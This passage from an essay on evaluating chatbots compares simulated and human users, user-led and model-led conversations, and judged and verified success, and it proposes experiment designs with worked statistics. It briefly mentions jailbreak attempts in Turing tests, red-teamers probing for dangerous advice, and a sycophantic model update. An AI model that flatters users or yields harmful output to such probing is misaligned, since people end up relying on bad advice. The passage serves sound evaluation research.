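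Better instructions did not solve the problem either. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on those tasks. But it became too uncertain, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They tried only one such prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better one may exist.

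People and simulated users also rated the agent differently. GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire as the human customers. Its ratings were higher than theirs by 55 per cent of the scale for how human-like the agent was and by 18 per cent for overall performance, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task. Evaluators should therefore keep simulated users' ratings of the experience separate from their judgements of task success.

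The people's verdicts often disagreed with the database check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it passed. These figures imply that the two measures disagree on nearly half of the conversations, even though their overall success rates are only about four points apart, at roughly 68 per cent for people and 63.6 per cent for the check. Some of the disagreement is probably due to errors in the check, since later audits found errors in this version of τ-bench.

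### When the simulated user changes

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by three or four points, so chance may account for part of the gap. Even so, a developer who changed the simulated user between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent.

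People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The agent averaged 50 per cent on these tasks with the simulated user and 45.2 per cent with American participants. These averages are close, but the two success rates differed by an average of about 15 points across the difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the Americans on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, but with only 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

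The first difference is probably exaggerated. The researchers ran each task five times to measure its difficulty, and an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Some of the "impossible" tasks would therefore have gone better on a second try with the same simulated user.

Testing with a single simulated user also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. The simulated results reflected the Black speakers' experience less accurately than the white speakers'.

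Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 49 per cent of cases and the user alone in 40 per cent. With people, they blamed the agent in 24 per cent and the user in 62 per cent. Some of the errors blamed on users were misunderstandings that a better agent might have caught by asking a question. An evaluator who relied on simulated users would see fewer of these misunderstandings.

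In both studies, the human customers were paid raters playing a part. Evaluators can give raters tasks with known outcomes, which people's own problems often lack. But a card that tells raters what they want removes much of the confusion a real customer brings, and they have little reason to care whether the refund arrives. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which an AI judge rated the person's role-playing as poor. Real customers may therefore differ from simulated ones even more than these raters did.

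### Skilled and hostile questioners

A defender of user-led testing could accept all this and reply that the evaluator chose the wrong users. A skilled questioner decides what to probe and follows up on evasive answers, which is impossible if the model controls the conversation. For example, every time Rocchia asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly whether data were missing, it admitted that they were.

Turing tests provide evidence about questioners, because the interrogator leads throughout and has one thing to find out. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang.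 They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

Most interrogators did not press very hard. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both. But few interrogators tried the unusual approaches, and those who did may simply have been better at the game. The student interrogators did better than those recruited online with nearly every approach.

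*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises simple versions of the test because people perform poorly in them. More time alone doesn't seem to fix this. When Jones and Bergen extended the conversations to 15 minutes, interrogators still picked GPT-5 rather than the real person as the human 59 per cent of the time. People who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did not do consistently better. The researchers did not specifically recruit experts, so the result shows only that familiarity with chatbots is not enough.

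People seem to judge a model more accurately when they question it themselves than when they read someone else's conversation with it. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave people transcripts of earlier Turing tests, and these readers were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old, and spotting a machine is a different task from spotting bad advice. But the finding supports letting a capable tester control the conversation instead of grading a transcript.

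AI companies employ testers to play the user before major releases. Some are specialists in subjects such as medicine or law, and others, known as red teams, try to make the model do something it shouldn't. They can find failures that ordinary use would rarely reveal. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. If 300 users have one conversation each, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of them will see the failure. If a red-teamer finds a way of asking that produces it one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

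Those 20 attempts would prove that the failure exists, but the one-in-ten rate wouldn't measure how often ordinary users meet it. If the red team found nothing, how reassuring that was would depend on the team's skill and how much time it had. Experts can miss failures too, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

The objection is right about failures that a good question can bring out. It doesn't apply when the failure is not asking or volunteering something, because an expert's good question brings up the point before the model has a chance to miss it. To expose these failures, the housing lawyer would have to write down what the model ought to raise, then avoid mentioning it and leave the model's mistakes uncorrected.

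### Matching the user to the claim

The person playing the user should know about as much as the people the evaluation's claim is about, and the judge should know more, so one person can rarely do both jobs. The choices for a model that gives housing advice might look like this.

| Claim | Who plays the user | Who or what decides | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants end up with correct advice | Tenants with no legal training | A housing lawyer who has seen each lease | Rare but serious failures |
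| The model's answers about housing law are accurate | Housing lawyers | The law itself, checked by a second lawyer | Failures to ask, because lawyers supply the facts |
| The model won't help to forge documents | Hostile questioners with a stated time limit | The documents it produces | How often ordinary users meet the failure |
| The new version asks for missing facts more often than the old one | Simulated users who reveal a fact only when asked | A record of which facts came out | Whether real tenants would understand and answer the questions |
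| People enjoy using the model | Tenants with their own problems | The tenants | Mistakes that they can't detect |

Paid raters can stand in for the tenants if the evaluator recruits people who resemble them and writes the cards carefully. Each card should describe the situation in everyday terms and perhaps include a copy of the lease, without marking the clause that matters. The evaluator should also recruit enough people from each group the claim covers to report each group's results separately.

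### Checking simulated users against people

Few evaluators can afford to have people repeat every simulated conversation. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The evaluator can then see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on 400 tasks with simulated users, then randomly picks 100 of the tasks, keeping the same mix of easy and hard ones. For each of these 100 tasks, one person works with the first model and a different person works with the second, so nobody repeats a task they have already tried. The results below are invented.

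| | Simulated users, all 400 tasks | Simulated users, the 100 tasks | People, the 100 tasks | Corrected estimate for all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81% | 80% | 62% | 63% |
| Model B | 73% | 72% | 66% | 67% |

The corrected estimate takes the simulated score on all the tasks and adds the difference between people and simulated users on the smaller set:

corrected score = simulated score on all tasks + (people's score − simulated score on the smaller set)

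For Model A, this is 81 + (62 − 80) = 63 per cent.

The simulated users overstated Model A's success by 18 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that Model A does worse with people than with simulated users. The six-point overstatement for Model B could be chance, because its margin of error is about 13 points.

The ranking is harder to settle. Model A led by eight points with simulated users, and Model B led by four with people, but the margin of error on Model B's lead is again about 13 points. The evaluator should report that the human conversations did not confirm Model A's lead, but should not claim that Model B is better. Detecting a true four-point difference would take about 1,100 human conversations with each model.

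Reading the transcripts may explain the gap sooner than collecting more scores would. The evaluator can count how often each kind of user volunteered the deciding fact before the model asked, and how often they objected to a mistake. If simulated tenants mentioned the fixed term in 85 of 100 opening messages and people mentioned it in 40 of 100, the simulated test rarely required the model to ask about it. The evaluator can tell the simulated tenant to hold the fact back and run the test again, but should compare the new results with those from a new group of people, since the old group's results guided the change.

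## When letting the model lead misleads the evaluator

User-led tests can miss a model's failure to ask for or volunteer information, but tests in which the model leads can also mislead an evaluator. Answering the model's questions may leave a person more satisfied with its reply and less inclined to check it.

### Two questions and less checking

*Is That Clear?* measured this effect on 180 people. Each used an AI assistant to work through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat in Chicago or buying a car. An on-screen brief listed the requirements. Half the participants got a reply straight away, and the other half got one after answering two questions about their preferences.

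Zheng and colleagues had prepared the replies in advance. Each participant saw one reply that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. In a smart lock task, for example, the brief required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty reply would fit that choice but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the fault just by comparing the reply with the brief.

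| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| All replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty replies whose fault the participant named | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faulty replies whose fault the participant later claimed to have noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
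| Replies for which the participant opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7), felt that it understood their needs better, and saw less need to double-check its replies. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the assistant or how useful they rated its replies. The non-significant differences in the table all point towards less scrutiny after answering questions. A larger study might confirm them, but this one does not establish that people noticed fewer faults.

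Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any reply, without making them much worse at telling good replies from bad. Some of that willingness was justified, because the replies suited them better. Participants asked for a change because of personal taste in 19 per cent of cases without questions and 11 per cent with them.

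Even so, inflation rose from about 13 points without questions to 27 with them, if accepting a reply unchanged counts as judging it a success. Only a third of the replies in each group met all the requirements. The 13-point figure is probably too low, since some people in that group rejected a reply because it didn't suit them and may have missed the broken requirement.

The extra acceptance came mostly from replies whose fault lay in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60 per cent of these replies and named the fault in 23 per cent. When the fault lay elsewhere, they accepted 43 per cent and named the fault in 37 per cent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. Alternatively, people may look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate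 the two explanations, because the participants who answered questions also got replies that matched their answers.

It also doesn't show that questions lead to worse outcomes, because the researchers gave both groups the same number of faulty replies, and a good question should prevent some faults. Suppose that 20 out of 100 replies would be faulty without questions. At the rates in the table, users would accept about eight of them (0.39 × 20 = 7.8). With questions, they would accept the same number if only 15 replies were faulty (0.52 × 15 = 7.8). The questions would therefore have to prevent more than a quarter of the faults for users to accept fewer mistakes.

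Asking the tenant about her lease would easily pass that test, because the answer prevents the main mistake. Asking whether she prefers a firm or friendly tone would not prevent that mistake, and might make her less likely to notice it. The figure of a quarter is only a rough guide, though, because two-thirds of the replies in the experiment were faulty, which may have affected how people read them, and the participants had no real lock or flat at stake.

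### The quizmaster's advantage

The person who asks the questions can also seem more knowledgeable than the person who answers them. In a 1977 experiment, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz paired students and randomly chose one of each pair as the questioner, who wrote ten challenging general-knowledge questions and put them to the other student, the contestant. Contestants got an average of four right, according to Russell's *The Correspondence Bias* (1992). Both students then rated their own and each other's general knowledge relative to their peers. In a second experiment, observers did the same.

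| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | Average | Average |
| Contestants | Well above average | Well below average |
| Observers | Exceptional | Average |

The questioners had based their questions on whatever they happened to know, so the gaps in their knowledge stayed hidden while the contestants' gaps showed. Only the questioners seem to have taken this advantage into account.

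To see what the quiz predicts for chats, suppose that a model and a tenant each know 60 out of 100 facts about housing law, and that the tenant is no more likely to know a fact if the model knows it. They can talk in three ways.

| Who asks ten questions | Model seems to know | Tenant seems to know |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about facts it knows | 10 | 6 |
| The tenant, about facts she knows | 6 | 10 |
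| The tenant, about facts she doesn't know | Up to 10 | 0 |

When the model asks the questions, it has the questioner's advantage and appears to know more than the tenant. When she asks about facts she knows, the advantage is hers, but she can accurately score the model at six out of ten. If she asks about facts she doesn't know, the model still gets about six right, but she can't tell which answers are wrong and may believe all ten. Based on the quiz, we should therefore expect a model to look too knowledgeable when it leads. We can't conclude that user-led chats are accurate, though, because most users ask about things they don't know.

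Having someone else judge the transcript may not help, since observers in the 1977 study were at least as impressed by the questioner as the contestants were.

The prediction is weaker for clarifying questions than for quiz questions. A quizmaster's question shows that she knows the answer, but a model that asks whether a lease has a fixed term shows only that it has linked leases with fixed terms. It may still be wrong about what follows from the answer. People could easily mistake the link for an understanding of what follows, as they could with the medical interviews in which models questioned patients almost faultlessly but left out their medical history.

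### What the raters were doing

Ross and colleagues concluded that contestants and observers did not adjust enough for the questioner's advantage. Other researchers have disputed this conclusion for decades, and some of their results suggest how far the quiz findings apply to chatbots.

One objection is that the raters had some reason for their judgement. Block and Funder pointed out that doing better at a task usually implies greater ability, and the questions were hard. Russell adds that students are used to a pass mark of 50 per cent, so four out of ten would look like a fail. In Russell's version, with 100 students, the questioner no longer seemed superior when the experimenter had supplied the questions and the contestant got six right. Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, also argue that observers judge reasonably in this situation.

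The impression may also be limited to the subjects discussed. When Sumpton and Gregson repeated the quiz, raters again thought the questioner had better general knowledge, but they rated the two people almost identically on subjects the quiz had not covered. If the same is true of chatbots, a model that asks good questions about leases might seem knowledgeable about housing law without seeming any better at arithmetic.

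Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and self-presentation in the quiz effect*, proposed that contestants were being modest. In their Australian study, the usual pattern appeared when people rated what had happened in the quiz, but not when they predicted how well each person would do in a future one. This suggests that contestants praised the questioner out of politeness without expecting much from them. Modesty is a less convincing explanation for the observers' ratings, since they were not rating themselves.

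The questioner's standing seems to matter too. *Empowering and legitimizing the fundamental attribution error* reports that both contestants and observers were more likely to attribute the result to ability when the questioner had power or when the roles seemed legitimate. A chatbot that a hospital or housing charity presents as its official adviser might therefore benefit more from asking questions than an unknown one, although participants in that study did not rate chatbots.

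An evaluator can borrow Gibbins and Walker's approach by asking users to predict the model's performance. After a chat, each user guesses how many of ten new housing questions the model would answer correctly, and the evaluator then puts those questions to the model. If users predict nine after a model-led chat and seven after a user-led one, and the model gets six, they have overestimated it by three questions in the first case and one in the second. A prediction has a right answer, so politeness should affect it less than it affects a rating of how clever the model seemed.

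### Questions that cover for a lack of understanding

ELIZA, the old chatbot that Jones and Bergen included in their Turing tests, is the classic case of a program that some users felt understood them because it asked them questions. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it to play a psychotherapist, and it turned what the user typed into a prompt to say more. If someone wrote that her sister was angry with her, it could ask about her family without knowing anything about sisters or anger. Fang (2019), in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, explains that the role suited the program because such a conversation works even if the therapist knows almost nothing about the real world.

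PARRY, a program written a few years after ELIZA, simulated a patient with paranoia and answered questions instead of asking them. Psychiatrists could not tell transcripts of its interviews from those of real patients. Both programs had roles that excused their odd replies, since people expect a therapist to deflect questions and a paranoid patient to be evasive. Having psychiatrists lead the interviews did not expose PARRY, so an evaluator should consider which odd replies a program's role excuses as well as who leads the conversation.

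A later chatbot shows how asking questions can keep a conversation going after it has misunderstood the user. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (Bowden, Juraska and colleagues, 2019) describes SlugBot, a semi-finalist in the 2018 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for social chatbots on its Alexa devices. One user asked SlugBot when the cellist Pablo Casals was born, and it gave the date. The user then asked for his most famous cello work, but the speech recogniser transcribed his name as "public songs". SlugBot said that it loved all kinds of music and asked whether to keep talking about music.

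SlugBot then asked for the user's favourite performer. When the user named Casals again, it replied, "Oh, I wish I knew more. Who else do you like?" The user named another cellist, and SlugBot promised to look into it and offered music trivia about Rihanna's part in the film *Battleship*. Bowden and colleagues present this as a way for the chatbot to stay on topic when it has not fully understood. It did stay on the topic of music, but the user never found out about the cello work.

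Today's models understand far more than SlugBot did, but they too can ask a question and then not use the answer. An evaluator can check for this by copying the conversation just after the model asks its question and giving each copy a different answer. In one copy the tenant says that her lease runs until August, and in the other that it is month to month. If the model writes the same letter in both, its question did not improve the advice, even if it made the model seem attentive.

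### When users dislike being led

Some people react badly when a chatbot takes the lead. Bowden and colleagues collected over 10,000 conversations with SlugBot in August 2018 and surveyed 16 more users in a laboratory. Users felt the chatbot controlled too much of the general chit-chat, and they found it hard to tell which topics it could handle.

Users still enjoyed SlugBot's stories and games, which it also led. In one game, SlugBot asked the user to choose between two imaginary situations, then gave its own choice with reasons that a paid crowd worker had written. Such exchanges made users think SlugBot was more intelligent and had more personality. In one conversation about dinosaurs, SlugBot failed to interpret the user's suggestion "let's talk about ourselves" and responded by starting this game, asking whether the user would rather face a T. rex or a brontosaurus. Users may have minded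 SlugBot's lead less in the games because their structure was predictable, but the games also had better material than the chit-chat, and the study can't show which made the difference.

Fang, who helped build the winner of the first Alexa Prize, points out that social chatbots have to push the conversation forward because many users begin without any goal. However, the number of turns in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.15 with the user's rating, so keeping people talking did not guarantee that they liked the conversation.

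More recent chatbots can provoke the same complaint. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion built on a language model. Day had a goal for each conversation, which the participants did not know about at first. Some felt pushed when it kept asking about their feelings. They felt that it was deliberately taking over when it said it was bored and wanted to change the subject. One participant said that it had "a mind of its own". The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether people would have preferred a chatbot that followed their lead.

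People who want company may object to steering more than people who want a problem solved. In *Is That Clear?*, participants rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness and mostly did not find them a burden. But an evaluator should expect users' ratings to be wrong in both directions. A tenant could give two stars to a model that saved her several months' rent by insisting on seeing her lease, and five stars to one that asked friendly questions and then got the law wrong.

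### Measuring how closely people check

The errors an evaluator can see depend on who leads the conversation. A model-led chat shows what the model asks, but the model may never have to answer a question it would get wrong. Evaluators should therefore judge both formats by verified success, and measure how closely users check the replies as well as how satisfied they are.

An evaluator can measure scrutiny by planting a known fault in some replies, leaving others correct, and recording how often people accept each kind. Both rates are necessary, because a user who rejected everything would catch every fault and still be a poor judge. The evaluator should place some faults in matters the model asked about and some elsewhere, since people may check the two differently. Afterwards, the evaluator should tell participants about the faults.

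Reading time is less informative. People who have just answered questions about a decision know more about it, so they may read faster without reading less carefully. Asking users whether they had doubts can also mislead. At the end of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific fault had accepted the faulty paragraph 24 per cent of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90 per cent of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92 per cent). An evaluator who treated suspicion as evidence of scrutiny would wrongly conclude that users were catching many of the faults they had accepted.

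## Running a fair comparison of formats

A model can look too good whoever leads, so an evaluator who wants to know whether user-led tests inflate judgments has to try the same models on the same tasks in more than one format. Suppose that there are two models and 40 housing problems like the tenant's. Each tester gets a brief in everyday language and a copy of the lease, and the evaluator randomly assigns the tester to one format:

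- In the user-led format, the tester opens every topic and asks the questions. The system prompt tells the model to answer without asking any.
- In the mixed format, neither side has instructions about who should lead.
- In the model-led format, the tester states the problem in one sentence and then only answers. The system prompt tells the model to ask what it needs and to advise when it is ready.

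Each tester uses only one format, because a tester who has just been asked what kind of lease she has will probably mention it unprompted next time. Each tester uses both models, on different tasks and in random order, and every task comes up equally often with each model in each format. The tasks should resemble real requests. If every task depended on a fact that testers overlook, the user-led format would almost certainly do worst.

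After each conversation, the tester writes down what she plans to do and says whether it will solve her problem. Her answer measures judged success. A housing lawyer who sees only the plan and the lease decides whether the plan would work, which measures verified success. If a tester gives up, the conversation counts as a verified failure, but she should still say whether she thinks her problem will be solved.

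The evaluator then codes the transcripts to check that the intended party led. *Effects of Variable Initiative on Linguistic Behavior*, by Smith and Gordon, shows why this check is needed. In their experiment, students repaired electronic circuits by talking to a computer. After the introduction, the students opened 9 per cent of the repair stages when the computer kept control and 37 per cent when it gave them control. The computer therefore opened most of the stages even when the students had control.

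Conversations where the wrong party led should stay in the analysis, counted under the format the evaluator assigned. Dropping them would remove the cases where a model was supposed to ask questions and didn't, and those may be its worst failures.

### Calculating inflation and compression

For each format,

inflation = judged success − verified success

compression ratio = spread of the models' scores in the user-led format / spread in the other format

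The spread is the gap between the scores when there are two models, but the standard deviation is a better measure when there are more. A ratio below 1 means the user-led format brings the scores closer together. The percentages below are invented.

| Format | Model A: judged / verified | Model B: judged / verified | Average inflation | Gap between models: judged / verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
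| User-led | 80 / 56 | 78 / 50 | 26 points | 2 / 6 points |
| Mixed | 84 / 70 | 76 / 58 | 16 points | 8 / 12 points |
| Model-led | 86 / 66 | 74 / 50 | 22 points | 12 / 16 points |

In the user-led format, inflation is 80 − 56 = 24 points for Model A and 78 − 50 = 28 points for Model B, an average of 26. This average is 10 points higher than in the mixed format and 4 points higher than in the model-led format. The compression ratio for judged scores is 2 / 8 = 0.25 against the mixed format and 2 / 12 ≈ 0.17 against the model-led format.

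The verified scores show that testers overrate Model B by four points more than Model A in every format, so this bias can't explain why the models' scores are closest when users lead. The models actually perform more alike when neither may ask questions, which suggests a coverage gap.

Ji and colleagues' score tables allow a similar calculation for their ten chatbots. The gap between the best and worst overall scores was 0.78 units when workers chose the topic and 0.82 when the researchers prescribed it, a ratio of 0.95. Letting workers choose the topic barely compressed the scores, but the user led the conversation in both cases.

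Ji and colleagues also rescaled each worker's ratings to correct for harsh or lenient scoring. That would be a mistake here because each tester uses only one format, so rescaling would also remove any leniency caused by the format itself.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose that the true success rates in two formats are 60 and 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator needs this many conversations in each format:

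*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 384. A common variant of the formula gives 388, so 390 is a safe round figure.

That assumes a different tester for every conversation. Ten conversations with one tester tell the evaluator less than ten with different testers, because some people are easier to please or better at explaining themselves. If each tester holds *m* conversations whose results correlate at *r*, the evaluator should multiply *n* by

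1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With ten conversations per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each format needs about 740 conversations. The evaluator can recruit 74 people per format for ten conversations each, or 390 people per format for one each.

This calculation applies to judged success or verified success taken separately. Inflation combines the two, so its sample size also depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree in a share *d* of conversations and inflation is *I*, then

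*v* = *d* − *I*²

*n* = 7.84 × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / (*I*₁ − *I*₂)²

If the two verdicts disagree on 30 per cent of conversations, the evaluator needs about 430 conversations per format to distinguish inflation of 20 points from inflation of 10, or about 820 if each tester has ten conversations. If the verdicts disagree on 47 per cent, roughly the rate implied by the customer-service figures from Zhou and colleagues, the evaluator needs about 700 per format, or about 1,330 with ten per tester.

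Suppose the invented table comes from 800 conversations per format, with ten per tester, a correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same tester, and disagreement on 30 per cent of conversations. The margin of error on a difference in inflation would then be about seven percentage points. The evaluator could conclude that the user-led format inflated judgments more than the mixed one, but its four-point difference from the model-led format could be due to chance.

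Compression is harder to estimate. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap between two models takes about 770 conversations with each model in each format, before allowing for testers who hold more than one conversation. The ratio of the gaps is especially unstable when one gap is tiny, so the evaluator should report the gaps themselves with their margins of error.

### What else could explain a difference

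Formats can differ in how long conversations take as well as in who leads. In Smith and Gordon's experiment, successful repairs took an average of 8.5 minutes when the computer kept control and 4.5 when it didn't. People might trust advice more simply because they spent longer getting it. The evaluator can set the same time limit and the same length for the final advice in every format. *Is That Clear?* kept its replies to about 200 words and showed both groups the same ten-second display of the assistant apparently searching. Adjusting for length statistically afterwards is less safe, because a format may affect judgments partly by making conversations longer. A better check would be to add a user-led group that has to send as many messages as the model-led group.

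Asking questions also gets the model more facts. If a model asks about the lease and then gives better advice, the improvement is a real benefit of the format, but it makes it hard to tell whether being asked questions changes how people judge advice. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can put the facts from a model-led conversation in the opening message of a new user-led one. If testers still judge the two formats differently when the advice is equally good, the extra facts are not the reason.

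Testers may also do badly in a format just because it is new to them. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues tested two versions of Elvis, a program that read out people's email over the telephone. One version led callers through a series of choices, such as "Select by Sender or Subject?" The other let them ask straight away for their messages from Kim. Callers rated how well they knew what they could say on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who had to take the lead, the rating rose from 2.33 after the first task to 3.67 after the third. Among those led by the program, it rose only from 3.67 to 4.00. If the test had stopped after one task, its results would have reflected callers' unfamiliarity as much as the format.

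The remedy is to have participants practice in their assigned format and to leave the practice conversations out of the results. Smith and Gordon gave students four practice problems, but the computer kept control in all of them, which may have given the computer-led format an advantage.

The people judging success may have opinions about chatbots that ask a lot of questions. Testers will see the format, but the evaluator can avoid telling them what the experiment is about. The lawyer should see only the plan and the lease. If outsiders also judge the advice, they should read it without the conversation that led to it, then guess which format it came from. If they guess better than chance, the advice still reveals the format.

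### Existing experiments

Several experiments vary who leads while keeping the task the same, but none measures inflation directly. Two of the closest used Elvis. Walker and colleagues randomly assigned 12 people to its two versions and gave everyone the same three tasks, such as finding out when and where a meeting was. After each call, people said whether they had finished and wrote down what they had learned, so the researchers had both judged and verified success. They found no significant difference between the versions in verified success or overall satisfaction. However, callers failed to complete the task in only three of the 36 calls, which is too few to show whether people overestimated their success more with one version.

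A larger experiment with Elvis, reported in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011), collected 219 calls from 73 people. Callers said they had finished the task in 87 per cent of calls when the program led and 80 per cent when they had more control, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also more satisfied when the program led (28.9 against 25.0 out of 40).

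These callers also wrote down what they had learned, but the paper uses only their own judgement of whether they had finished, because earlier results suggested that it predicted satisfaction better. Nobody compared those judgements with the written answers to calculate how much callers overestimated their success. The program also recognised speech much more accurately when it led the dialogue, because it had told callers which words to use. That advantage would not exist in a text chat.

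In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan had 20 people use a telephone program to find train times, with one correct train for each of four tasks. They randomly assigned people to start with either the program or the caller in the lead, and let half of each group change who led during the call. Verified success was 80 per cent for people who could make this change and 55 per cent for those who couldn't. This is good evidence for letting users choose, but the paper does not report success separately for the two starting formats. The program also confirmed what it had heard when it started in the lead but not when the caller did, so any difference between the two formats might have come from the confirmations.

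Research on recent models has similar gaps. In the main experiment in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version of it trained to ask for context, in random order. The trained version asked a clarifying question in 88 per cent of its first replies, compared with 8 per cent for the original, so the experiment passed the check on who led the conversation.

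In an experiment by Sayres and colleagues, people found the version that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which version to use in future. The researchers did not check whether the answers were right, so the experiment shows how people judged the answers but not whether those judgments were inflated. The questioning version also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, and this layout may have raised its ratings.

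*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a task in which one partner described 12 baskets and the other had to pick them out and put them in order. In 22 pairs a person led by describing the baskets to GPT-5.2, and in 17 pairs GPT-5.2 led by describing them to a person. When the model led, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round over four rounds. When the person led, accuracy started lower and did not improve.

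People rated the model poorly in both roles, so leading did not make it look good when it was failing. But the ratings covered qualities such as helpfulness, not whether the baskets were in the right order, so the difference between ratings and accuracy doesn't measure inflation. Only the partner giving the descriptions knew the right order, so when Zeng and colleagues changed who led, they also changed who had the information.

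Two other experiments show why the model should stay constant. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) reports more success and higher satisfaction when a robot and a person shared the lead than when the person mostly led, but the two robots ran on different systems. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) used the same language model and settings in three programming assistants, one that waited for requests and two that offered help unprompted. It also varied the order in which people used them. An experiment on inflation could copy that design and add verified outcomes.

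*Is That Clear?* comes closest to isolating people's judgment, and its figures imply more inflation with questions than without. But it used prewritten replies, so the questions could not prevent a mistake.

### A version for one week

A team with a week to spare should drop one model and one format. Comparing the user-led and mixed formats is usually most informative, since a released chatbot can normally ask questions if it needs to. Forty testers with five conversations each would provide 100 conversations per format:

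1. On Monday, write 20 tasks with answer keys and the instructions for each format. To save time, the team can use questions that already have known answers, as *ChatBench* (2025) does in its tests of people working with chatbots.
2. On Tuesday, hold ten trial conversations and check who led. Replace any task that everybody or nobody gets right.
3. On Wednesday and Thursday, run the 200 conversations.
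4. On Friday, have someone who can't see the format score the outcomes. Calculate inflation for each format, then read the conversations that testers wrongly judged successful.

If verdicts disagree on 30 per cent of conversations and each tester's results correlate at 0.1, this version has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in inflation of about 23 points. Finding no significant difference would therefore not mean that the formats are equally trustworthy. The team would still finish the week with its own estimates of the disagreement rate and the correlation, which it needs to plan a full experiment. It would also have collected failures that users missed, and ten of those may be enough to reveal a question the model should have asked.

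The trial conversations are worth the day they take. Before its main experiment, *Is That Clear?* showed 21 people one reply that broke a stated requirement and one that contained a factual error. Six identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements.

### What to report

Even an evaluator who tests only one format can tell readers what it was. A report should state:

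- who could open topics, ask questions and end the conversation, with the exact instructions to both sides
- how often each side did open topics and ask questions
- who played the user, what they knew beforehand and how the evaluator assigned them to formats
- what share of the tasks lacked a fact that the model needed
- judged and verified success for the same conversations, who decided each, and what they could see
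- the average length of the conversations and any limits on it
- the number of testers as well as conversations, with margins of error that allow for repeated testers
- how many conversations the evaluator excluded or testers abandoned, in each format
- the version of the model and the dates of the test.

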